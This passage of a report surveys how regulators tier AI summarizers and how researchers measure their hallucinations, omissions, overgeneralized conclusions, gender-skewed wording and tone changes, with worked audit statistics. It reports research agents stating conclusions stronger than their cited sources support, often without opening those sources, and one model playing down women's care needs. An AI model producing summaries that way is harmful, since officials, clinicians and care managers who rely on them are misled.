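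NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains that its clinical safety standards apply to every digital product, whether or not it is a medical device. The supplier has to produce a safety case, and the hospital or practice needs its own, along with a hazard log and a monitoring plan. NHS England wants buyers to ask for evidence of how often the product makes errors or omits information, and to find out whether its summaries are extractive or abstractive. It warns, for example, that a scribe may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

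In England, an AI scribe can be in the lowest class under device law and still need evidence about its errors under the health service's own rules. The EU's Article 6(3) filter, by contrast, frees an exempt system from the AI Act's accuracy requirement. But England's checks depend on how well local staff carry them out. Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's national registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

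Both bodies also place much of the burden on the clinician. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders that the MHRA's chief executive also signed, they state that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving any output before relying on it for patient care. They also ask boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reported in August that HSSIB, the body that investigates safety in English health care, had launched an investigation.

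### Judges in England and Wales

The judiciary has no formal risk tiers. It advises judges which uses of AI are suitable and holds them responsible for the results. The current advice, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), dates from 8 October 2025 and replaced an April version. The guidance also applies to clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff.

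Burges Salmon's *Updated guidance on AI for judicial office holders* lists summarizing among the suitable uses of AI, along with drafting presentations, managing email and transcribing meetings, as practical support for routine work. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* notes that the judiciary warns against using AI for legal research or analysis. Of all the tests in the three countries, the judiciary's comes closest to tiering purely by task, because it separates uses by the kind of operation.

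A judge can apply the distinction between summarizing and analysis quickly, without a questionnaire or a lawyer, but the two overlap in legal work. A program that condenses 80 pages of argument into one has to select the points that matter, and the parties in a disputed case disagree about which points those are. For a similar reason, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat summaries of the key arguments in a court transcript as possibly high-risk.

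Two other rules limit the danger. Judges must avoid any use that could breach confidentiality or privacy, so they cannot paste a private case file into a public chatbot. They are also personally responsible for everything produced in their name, as a senior judge repeats in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the judiciary's announcement of the new guidance. That responsibility gives a judge a strong reason to check a summary, but it offers less protection to a litigant who never learns that the judge used one.

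### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's rules for federal departments give the clearest answer on summaries. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers. The directive can therefore cover a tool that only summarizes for an official and makes no decisions itself.

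The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists five conditions for the directive to apply to a system. A federal department must use the system, and it must have developed, bought or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020. The system must be in use, not just in testing. It must replace or assist human judgment in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision.

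Two of the guide's examples are summaries, and only one is covered, because it is connected to a decision about a person. It summarizes relevant information about a client, which officers use to determine eligibility for a programme. The other summarizes an unclassified news article for colleagues.

Once the directive applies, the department has to work out how serious the effects could be. It does this with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 of these points and the impact on people for 52, including how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. The type of decision accounts for only 8. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

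| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. A file summarizer that scored 90 points for risk, or 53% of 169, would be in Level III. The deduction would lower its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and move it to Level II.

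The change affects which safeguards apply. As of April 2024, the directive required the deputy head, the department's most senior official, to approve a Level III system, and required its users to complete training courses. It required neither for Level II. A person also had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but this adds little protection for a summarizer, because a person makes the decision anyway. Even a Level I summarizer gets some scrutiny, because duties such as testing, monitoring outcomes and telling people how they can challenge a decision apply at every level.

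However, a weakness of the questionnaire is that a department must choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. A department that has never studied how its summarizer performs for people with different backgrounds could therefore score lower than one that has looked and found a problem.

### One file summarizer under five tests

The table shows how the five tests apply to a program that summarizes a person's file for the official, doctor or judge who will make a decision about that person. In this example, the program adds no recommendations of its own.

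| Who uses it | What the class depends on | Result | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | The summary's weight in the decision, and the decision's effect | High-impact if staff decide mainly from the summary | Staff base their decisions on the full file |
| US doctor | Whether the software recommends anything, and whether the doctor can review the basis | Probably not a device | A recommendation whose basis the doctor cannot review |
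| British doctor | The purpose the manufacturer states | Not a device | Suggested diagnoses, or a claim to guide treatment |
| Judge in England or Wales | The kind of task | Suitable use, if the file stays confidential | A request for legal analysis |
| Canadian federal department | Any role in a decision about a client, then a score for risk | Covered, at Level I to IV | Use outside administrative decisions, such as research |

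The classifications differ partly because the rules regulate different things. The FDA and the MHRA regulate products on sale, so they look at the product and its advertising. OMB and the Canadian government regulate how the state treats people, so they focus on the effect of a decision. This also explains why human review counts for more in medicine. The MHRA's examples of exempt summarizers all assume that a clinician will review the text, and the FDA exempts decision support only if the clinician has a chance to review it. In American and Canadian government offices, having a human reviewer does not remove a tool from the stricter class.

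None of the five tests separates classes by measured error rate. A summarizer that omits something important from one file in 10 can receive the same class as one that does so in one file in 1,000.

The sharpest disagreement is between OMB and Canada, over reliance. Canada covers any summary that an officer sees while making a decision. This rule is easy to apply, but it makes departments complete the questionnaire even for summaries that hardly anyone relies on. OMB's test is closer to the likely harm, since a summary that nobody relies on can do little damage. But reliance can grow after launch. If caseloads double and staff stop opening the full files, a summarizer becomes high-impact without any change to the software. A chief AI officer may reopen a classification at any time, but the memo requires agencies to watch for changes in how staff use a tool only if they have already classed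 it as high-impact.

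## Measuring how often summaries contain unsupported claims

Setting a summarizer's risk tier by its error rate requires first deciding what counts as an error and who judges it. These choices greatly affect the measured rate. Tests published a few months apart in 2025 found error rates of under 5% and over 10% for the same model.

### Splitting a summary into claims

Researchers usually split a summary into claims, meaning short statements that they can check one at a time, and compare each claim with the source. Here is a one-sentence summary of the sleeping-tablet trial described earlier:

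> A clinic gave a new sleeping tablet, already on sale in pharmacies, to 60 adults, and 36 of them slept longer.

The summary makes four claims: a clinic tested a new sleeping tablet, 60 adults took it, pharmacies already sell it, and 36 of the adults slept longer. The source supports all but the claim about pharmacies. The error rate is therefore 25% if the researcher counts claims, and 100% if they count summaries that contain an error.

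*ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, automates the process. One language model splits each summary into claims. Another gives each claim a score of 1 if the source fully supports it, 0.5 if the source partly supports it and 0 if it has no support. The result is an average:

faithfulness = sum of the claim scores ÷ number of claims

This formula covers only the claims that restate the source. Claims that add background explanation go in a separate group, so a summary can score 1 and still contain a good deal of added material.

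The error rate per claim depends on how the text is split into claims. "36 of 60 adults under 50 slept longer" could be one claim or three, and a finer split usually lowers the measured rate. Counting the summaries with at least one unsupported claim avoids this problem, but treats a summary with one bad claim in 20 the same as one that is wrong throughout. If 100 summaries of 20 claims each contain 20 unsupported claims in total, the rate by claim is 1%, while the rate by summary could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors are in one summary, to 20%, if each is in a different one.

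Splitting can also hide errors in the links between claims. In the earlier Everest summary, every separate statement came from the article, and only the words "that's why" were misleading. A checker will catch this only by treating the causal link as a separate claim. Checking the claims in a summary also can't reveal what the summary leaves out.

The result also depends on what counts as support. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries by people and by language models, using four automatic checkers that look for evidence outside the source. The human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. Earlier studies that accepted only the source as evidence had found the models' summaries more consistent than people's. That earlier result is some evidence for the low tier, because when a summarizer replaces a hurried employee, it should be compared with that employee's summaries,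 which also contain errors.

### How far human annotators agree

Researchers usually test automatic methods against human judgements. Maynez and colleagues used human judgements in 2020 to identify hallucinations in single-sentence news summaries, and developers still use this data to test models. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, uses 1,250 of these summaries as a yes-or-no test. The summaries are difficult to judge because their wording differs so much from the articles' that shared words are a weak sign of faithfulness.

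Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, did similar work on summaries by 10 newer language models. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, examined 660 summaries of 66 short passages. They marked each suspicious stretch of text and gave it one of three labels:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that the reader would not welcome.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that common knowledge or logic supports, so a reader might accept it.
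- **Questionable:** a borderline case on which people may reasonably differ.

The models' ranking depends on which kinds of hallucination are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the 10 models, with a rate of 49%, when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh, with 84%, when all three kinds did. The researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, which is why the rates are so high and do not describe ordinary use.

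Even specialists found the annotation hard. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was sometimes as low as 0 when the annotators worked alone. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.75 for clearly faithful summaries and clear errors, but only 0.58 when questionable cases were a separate category.

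Annotators may also be too lenient when they give a whole summary a single label. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models score every sentence in four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. In two collections, the human labels followed the average sentence score more closely than the usual definition, which suggests that people accept a summary when most of it is right. The evidence from the other two was mixed.

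An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful", and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Such summaries made up 2% to 40% of those labelled faithful, depending on the collection. Reviewers who judge only whether a summary looks accurate overall are therefore likely to undercount errors.

### Detectors and language models as judges

A trained detector is a model that scores how well a source supports its summary. Alternatively, a general language model can grade the summary, which researchers call using it as a judge. Both methods cost far less than human annotation. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a judge evaluated customer-support notes about 15 times faster than human annotators and came closer to an expert's labels on almost every measure.

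Automatic detectors of unsupported claims do badly on hard cases. Bao and colleagues tested 12 automatic methods, including trained detectors and model judges, by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries a method catches and the share of good ones it passes. Guessing scores 50%, and the best method in the first version of the study scored 58%. The methods would have scored higher on easier summaries, but organisations need the most help with the hard ones.

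The evidence on model judges is more favourable, but it varies with the material. In *ReLay*, the judge matched the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 claims, while pairs of annotators agreed on 86% to 90%. The judge matched the human majority on only 60% of summaries when deciding whether a summary reinforced bias about protected groups.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because most claims in most summaries are supported. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

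kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 10% of claims as unsupported. They would agree on 82% of claims by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so if they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5.

*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) used this measure on facts from meeting summaries. The judge's kappas with two annotators were 0.76 and 0.71 on whether a summary was complete, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other. Its kappas on faithfulness were 0.62 and 0.57, lower than the annotators' own agreement.

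Judges can also do well on the examples used to set them up and then do worse on new ones. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions on 540 examples and tested them on 108 others. With Kimi as the judge, kappa stayed at 0.71, but with DeepSeek it fell from 0.56 to 0.35. A judge may also rate the same text differently when it is run again, according to *Rating Roulette* (2025). In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) found that model judges tend to rate faithfulness higher than people do.

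These errors matter most when hallucinations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 summaries contain a hallucination, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean summaries will flag about 59, giving a measured rate of nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the most accurate of the five judges disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences. Newer and larger models may do better, but a judge with that error rate cannot show that a summarizer is wrong less than 1% of the time. It is more useful for choosing which summaries a person should read.

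### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known source of published error rates is the *Hallucination Leaderboard* from Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from a customer's own documents. Vectara asks each language model to summarize the same collection of texts, then uses its own trained detector, HHEM, to score each summary from 0 to 1. It counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. A single unsupported claim can be enough to make the whole summary count as a hallucination.

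Until late 2025, the collection consisted of 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. The rates covered the 831 documents that every model summarized. In August 2025, five models had rates below 1%, and the lowest was 0.6%. At rates this low, the ranking means little, since the difference between 0.6% and 0.9% is two or three summaries. Vectara said models had become clustered at the top, and introduced a harder test in November 2025.

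The new collection has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Under the new instructions, the model must not infer anything or use its own knowledge, and must keep the summary within 20% of the article's length.

Rates rose sharply for several models that appear in both tests:

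| Model | Short documents, August 2025 | Harder set, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high reasoning effort, 4.9% at minimal | Over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate on the harder set, although more than 40 models had ranked ahead of it in August. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also above 10%. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles and generally higher for long ones.

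Part of the increase may come from counting summaries that contain an unsupported claim, rather than individual claims. A longer article allows a longer summary, which makes more claims and is therefore more likely to contain an unsupported one, even if the error rate per claim stays the same. The errors would still matter to someone who reads the whole summary, but the rates do not show how much harder it became to get each claim right.

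The same model doing the same task can have very different error rates on different documents, which is the important result for risk tiers. A regulator who reads that a model hallucinates in 1.4% of summaries learns little about how often it will hallucinate when summarizing a 200-page benefits file. The figures are from November 2025, and developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figures are better evidence of how documents affect error rates than of how any current product performs.

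Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells the detector that produces the rates, along with a tool that corrects hallucinations, and advertises both at the end of its announcement of the new test. In August 2025 its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth on the leaderboard. Vectara made the old summaries public but keeps the new articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test and prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

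Vectara's researchers have been open about the weakness of detectors. Several of them worked on FaithBench, where HHEM-2.1, the detector used for the August ranking, had a balanced accuracy of 56%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes another of their responses, a model judge called FaithJudge that is given examples of hallucinations labelled by people. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches for documents and then answers from them. The leaderboard's broad pattern is credible, but small differences in rank are not a good reason to choose one summarizer over another.

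### Why reasoning models did worse

Many of the models above 10% are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Vectara's announcement did not explain why they did badly. They may be drawing conclusions from the text when instructed only to condense it. Even a sensible conclusion counts as a hallucination if the source does not support it.

*HalluWorld* (2026) offers some indirect evidence for this. It compared models' answers about artificial worlds whose facts the researchers controlled, and did not test summaries. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% for what it could read directly from the material, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% for causes and consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to invent plausible intermediate steps.

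Length is another possible cause, since some reasoning models write longer summaries. On the old leaderboard, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 202 words and had a rate of 16.1%. But DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 14.3% while averaging only 77 words, about the same length as many models with far lower rates.

Reasoning does not always make summaries less faithful. On Vectara's short documents, GPT-5 did better with high reasoning effort than with minimal effort, and the reasoning model o3-mini-high was one of the five models below 1%. Yuan and Zhang compared three of OpenAI's reasoning models with GPT-4.1 on eight collections of texts, and GPT-5 had the best average faithfulness scores on two automatic measures. The reasoning models' advantage was greatest on long texts, the opposite of what one would expect from Vectara's results. But Yuan and Zhang also found that giving a reasoning model more effort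 could make its summaries less consistent with the source. The studies used different texts, instructions and detectors, so the cause of these differences is uncertain, and an organisation should test the exact settings it plans to use.

Tests of newer models provide limited evidence. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summarizing clinical trials. An annotator scored 51 summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness, and unsupported claims had the worst average, at 1.55. The three models had broadly similar scores. One person's ratings of 51 summaries are too little evidence to rank the models, but they suggest that unsupported claims remained a common problem.

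Some hallucination tests measure how reliable a model's knowledge is rather than how well it summarizes. One of them, AA-Omniscience by the firm Artificial Analysis, rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Because it tests recall from memory, a poor score does not show that a model's summaries are unfaithful.

### What a 1% error rate means

A low error rate per claim can still produce many faulty summaries. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, and a summary makes 20 claims. The chance that a given claim is sound is 0.99, so if errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The chance of at least one unsupported claim is therefore

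1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a 100-claim summary has a 63% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. For only 1% of 20-claim summaries to contain one, the rate per claim would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Errors are probably not independent, since a confusing document may cause several at once. If they cluster, fewer summaries contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. Shorter summaries should be less likely to contain errors because they make fewer claims. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) reports that simple constraints such as length limits reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30%.

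The second calculation concerns what an auditor can conclude from a clean result. Suppose the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the auditor can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of summaries checked:

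3 ÷ 300 = 1%

An office that produces 100,000 summaries a year could pass this audit and still issue nearly 1,000 faulty ones. It would need a sample of about 3,000 summaries without an error to rule out a rate above 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only two-thirds of faulty summaries, a clean sample of 300 rules out only rates above about 1.5%.

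For most low-stakes tools, auditing several thousand summaries would cost more than the errors it would prevent, which is a fair argument for sorting these tools by task or purpose instead.

### How to audit a summarizer

An organisation measuring its own summarizer can use much of FaithBench's method, but should draw its sample differently. FaithBench selected hard cases to test detectors. Estimating an error rate requires a random sample of summaries from real use, along with the documents the system received. The supplier's demonstration files are likely to be cleaner than the organisation's own.

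If long or complicated documents are rare, the auditor should sample them separately to get enough to judge. The overall rate must then weight each group by its share of all summaries. Suppose 90% of an office's summaries are of short letters and 10% are of long files. The auditor checks 150 of each and finds errors in 2% of the letter summaries and 10% of the file summaries. The overall rate is 2.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%), not the 6% that a simple average would give. The auditor should also report the 10% error rate for long files, because the overall rate doesn't show it.

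Before the audit begins, the organisation should write down its severity grades. Four are probably enough. The examples below refer to the sleeping-tablet trial:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source supports the claim | "Nine people reported dizziness" |
| 1 | Unsupported, but unlikely to affect what the reader does | "The clinic is in a large town" |
| 2 | Gives a wrong impression of something relevant | "Three people reported dizziness" |
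| 3 | Could change a decision or lead to harm | "The tablet is safe with blood-pressure medicine" |

The grade for the same error can differ between offices, so people who know how staff use the summaries should help write the definitions. Each summary gets the grade of its worst claim, as in FaithBench. The auditor can then report grade 3 errors separately, so that many trivial additions do not hide a few dangerous ones.

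Two raters should grade each summary claim by claim, without seeing each other's grades or the verdict of any automatic judge. They should start with a pilot. Bao and colleagues piloted 30 summaries and found that some passages contradicted themselves and others required knowledge of European sports terms that their annotators lacked. After the main round, the raters discuss their disagreements, and a third person can settle any that remain. The report should give the raters' level of agreement before this discussion, because low agreement means that the definitions are unclear or the raters are missing errors.

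A model judge can reduce the raters' work by screening many more summaries and flagging suspicious ones for them to read. The auditor should first compare the judge's grades with human grades on summaries that weren't used to write its instructions. The raters should also read a random sample of the summaries it passes, to estimate how many errors it misses.

The final report should state the number of summaries, the unit of counting and the range of plausible rates. If 6 of 300 summaries contain a grade 3 error, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%. Raters also need to check each source for important information the summary left out, and record omissions separately. The organisation should repeat the audit when the supplier changes the model or the instructions, or when staff start using the tool for a different kind of document.

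## Omission, overgeneralization and slant in accurate-looking summaries

A summary can pass a claim-by-claim check with a perfect score and still lead its reader to the wrong decision. Here is an invented note by a social worker:

> Mrs Hale, 84, lives alone. She washes and dresses herself and cooks most days. She has fallen three times since March, and after one fall she lay on the floor until a neighbour came. Her daughter visits on Sundays. She does not want carers in the house.

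One possible summary is: "Mrs Hale, 84, lives alone. She washes and dresses herself, cooks most days and sees her daughter on Sundays. She does not want carers." Another is: "Mrs Hale, 84, lives alone and has fallen three times since March. After one fall she lay on the floor until a neighbour came."

The note supports every claim in both summaries. But a care manager would probably close the case after reading only the summary that omits the falls, and arrange an urgent visit after reading only the one that includes them.

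### Why omission is hard to score

To score omissions, a researcher needs to know what the summary should have contained. The usual methods are to compare it with a reference summary written by a person, or to list the important facts in the source and count how many of them the summary includes:

coverage = relevant facts in the summary ÷ relevant facts in the source

The difficulty is that different readers need different facts. Suppose a falls clinic needs to know that Mrs Hale lives alone, that she has fallen three times, and that she once lay on the floor until someone came. A meal delivery service needs to know that she lives alone, that she cooks most days, and that her daughter visits on Sundays. The two summaries then score as follows:

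| Summary | Coverage for the falls clinic | Coverage for the meal service |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the falls | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reports the falls | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Each summary is complete for one reader and poor for the other, so neither can serve as the single correct reference.

*Faithful by Design* points out that one clinical trial may need separate summaries for health professionals, patients, and the insurers or health services that pay for treatment. Professionals need to know the dosing and which patients the trial admitted. Patients need a plain comparison of risks and benefits. Payers want to know whether the treatment met the trial's main goal and how it compares with others. The models in the study received separate instructions for each audience, and their summaries averaged 2.71 out of 3 for balanced reporting of good and bad results, far better than their score for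 unsupported claims. This is mildly encouraging for tools that are told who the reader is, although the sample was small.

An organisation can measure omissions if it first decides what the summary is for. For example, a council could require every summary of a care record to mention falls, recent hospital stays and whether the person lives alone, then count how often one of these is missing. A general assistant that summarizes whatever the user pastes in has no such list. This is a strong argument for basing risk tiers on purpose instead of task, since whether an omission is an error depends on what the summary is for.

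Where a fact appears in a document may also affect whether a model leaves it out. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* that about 6% of summaries clearly favoured the beginning of the source over its middle. They tested small or older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the figure is weak evidence about current products, but an auditor can easily check whether a tool tends to miss facts from later pages.

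### Broader claims in summaries of research

Overgeneralization is easier to measure, because researchers can compare the wording of a summary's conclusion with the original. Peters and Chin-Yee did this for 4,900 summaries by 10 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and the other 600 were of 100 full-length medical articles.

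Two specialists classed the conclusions in each text as "generalized" if they showed any of the three signs described earlier, such as a missing quantity or the present tense, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher independently coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.79 and 0.95, which is high for judgements about language.

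One of the trials found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar in young people better than a placebo over 26 weeks. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for the condition in young people. The summary omits the doses, the period and the placebo, and a doctor could take it as a general assurance of safety. A claim-by-claim check may well pass it, because the trial supports a similar claim.

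Across all the models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The difference was statistically significant for six of the 10 models, but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo or any of the three Claude models. Among the 100 medical abstracts, only 20 had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of their summaries did, first when the researchers simply asked for a summary and then when they told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

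| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstract summaries, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of something find it harder to avoid. They did not test this explanation, and they tried only one wording of the request. Still, an organisation cannot assume that asking for accuracy will reduce overgeneralization.

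Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but many chat products do not let users change this setting.

These figures show how often the wording became broader, but broader wording doesn't always mislead readers. For instance, the researchers counted a change from "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" in a summary of a study on coffee and heartbeats, though few readers would act differently because of it.

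People who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable statements, which would teach models to drop qualifications. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another explanation for overgeneralized summaries. It compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret generic statements, such as "the treatment reduces pain", which do not say how many people they apply to. The models may interpret such statements more broadly than the scientists who write them intend, and then summarize them accordingly.

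### Overstated conclusions in 2026 models

No direct replication with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The closest study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), examined seven systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. It uses "smoothing" to mean stating a conclusion that some of the evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify.

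One report they examined named three techniques that each make a model cheaper to run, and concluded that using all three would keep response times down. None of the cited papers had tested the combination, but they supported each technique in particular settings, so checking the techniques one by one would not reveal the problem.

To measure smoothing, the researchers extracted the main conclusions from each report. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the overstatement is serious enough to mislead.

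Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6 reached that level, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude was the most cautious model family in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but here it did worse than OpenAI's models. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that it is risky to choose a summarizer by an old ranking from another kind of document.

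A human annotator agreed that the overstatement was serious in only 62% of the conclusions the judge had flagged, and two annotators gave the same score to 58% of conclusions. The gap between the best and worst systems is probably too wide for these disagreements to explain, but the individual percentages are rough.

Singha Roy and colleagues also tested two remedies on one of the four sets. They gave the system the full text of the documents it had cited, and they instructed it to calibrate its claims to the evidence. These are the shares of conclusions that still scored 3 or more:

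| Condition | Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Calibration instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The systems had originally worked mostly from search results. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, so they had often not read the qualifications that their reports left out. A tool that summarizes one complete document has the full text, so it should do better than these research systems. But even with full documents and good instructions, Luna seriously overstated one in eight of its conclusions.

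### The same care record for a man and a woman

Omissions do more damage when they consistently affect the same group of people. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this using a London council's records on 617 older people. Each record included a social worker's description of the person's care needs.

Rickman used a language model to make a second version of every description, changing only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He removed texts where the change would not make sense, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. Four models then summarized both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. If a model treats men and women alike, the two sets of summaries should differ only by chance.

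Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure. Google's Gemma, released in the same year and similar in size, showed the largest differences of the four models. It used 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health when the subject was a man. It used "complex", often of a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Its summaries about women more often contained "despite", as in managing well despite an illness.

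These pairs come from Gemma's summaries of records that were identical apart from gender:

| Summary for a man | Summary for a woman |
|---|---|
| Treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" after a fall | Had "subsequent health complications" after a fall |
| Referred after "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | The text describes her "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
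| Has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent" |

Most of these differences came from omission. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary included a diagnosis that was not in the record. A reviewer who compared one woman's summary with her record would find vague wording but little that was false, and would have to compare many pairs to see the pattern.

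Councils allocate care according to need, and managers use records to decide how urgently to act. A manager who reads that a man has a complex history and poor mobility, and that a woman with the same needs is independent, may offer him help sooner or offer him more help. Visiting the person should correct some of this, but Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a visit to correct all of it.

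The study measured wording and did not follow any decisions, so it does not show that a woman would receive less care. The average differences were also much smaller than the examples suggest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the texts were at most 500 words long, whereas a full care record can span decades.

The comparison between Llama 3 and Gemma matters more for risk tiers than the rates do. Both models summarized the same records for the same purpose, but only Gemma treated men and women differently. The council could not have told from the task or the intended purpose which model to buy. The European Commission's draft exemption for summaries of asylum interviews requires them to be "neutral" but doesn't define the term, and many of Gemma's summaries could pass as neutral even though they play down women's problems.

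### Changes of tone and false balance

A summary can keep the facts and change how they come across. The largest study of this is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), by Xia, Batorski and colleagues. In February and March 2026, they summarized 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets with the summary functions of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They then used language models and other classifiers to compare each article's tone with that of its three summaries.

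The browsers' summaries were usually calmer than the articles. They reduced anger for 56% of the articles that expressed it and added anger for only 2% of the others. Fear was an exception, since the summaries reduced it for 21% of fearful articles but introduced it for 12% of the others. The summaries were also more neutral than the original for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones.

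Many readers would welcome the calmer summaries. Partisan and negative reporting can deepen hostility between parties and put people off the news altogether. The summaries also removed most clickbait. But an angry or alarmed tone can tell readers how serious an event is, and openly partisan language lets them see where the writer stands. A calm summary of a partisan article may keep its one-sided choice of facts while removing the words that would have alerted readers to it.

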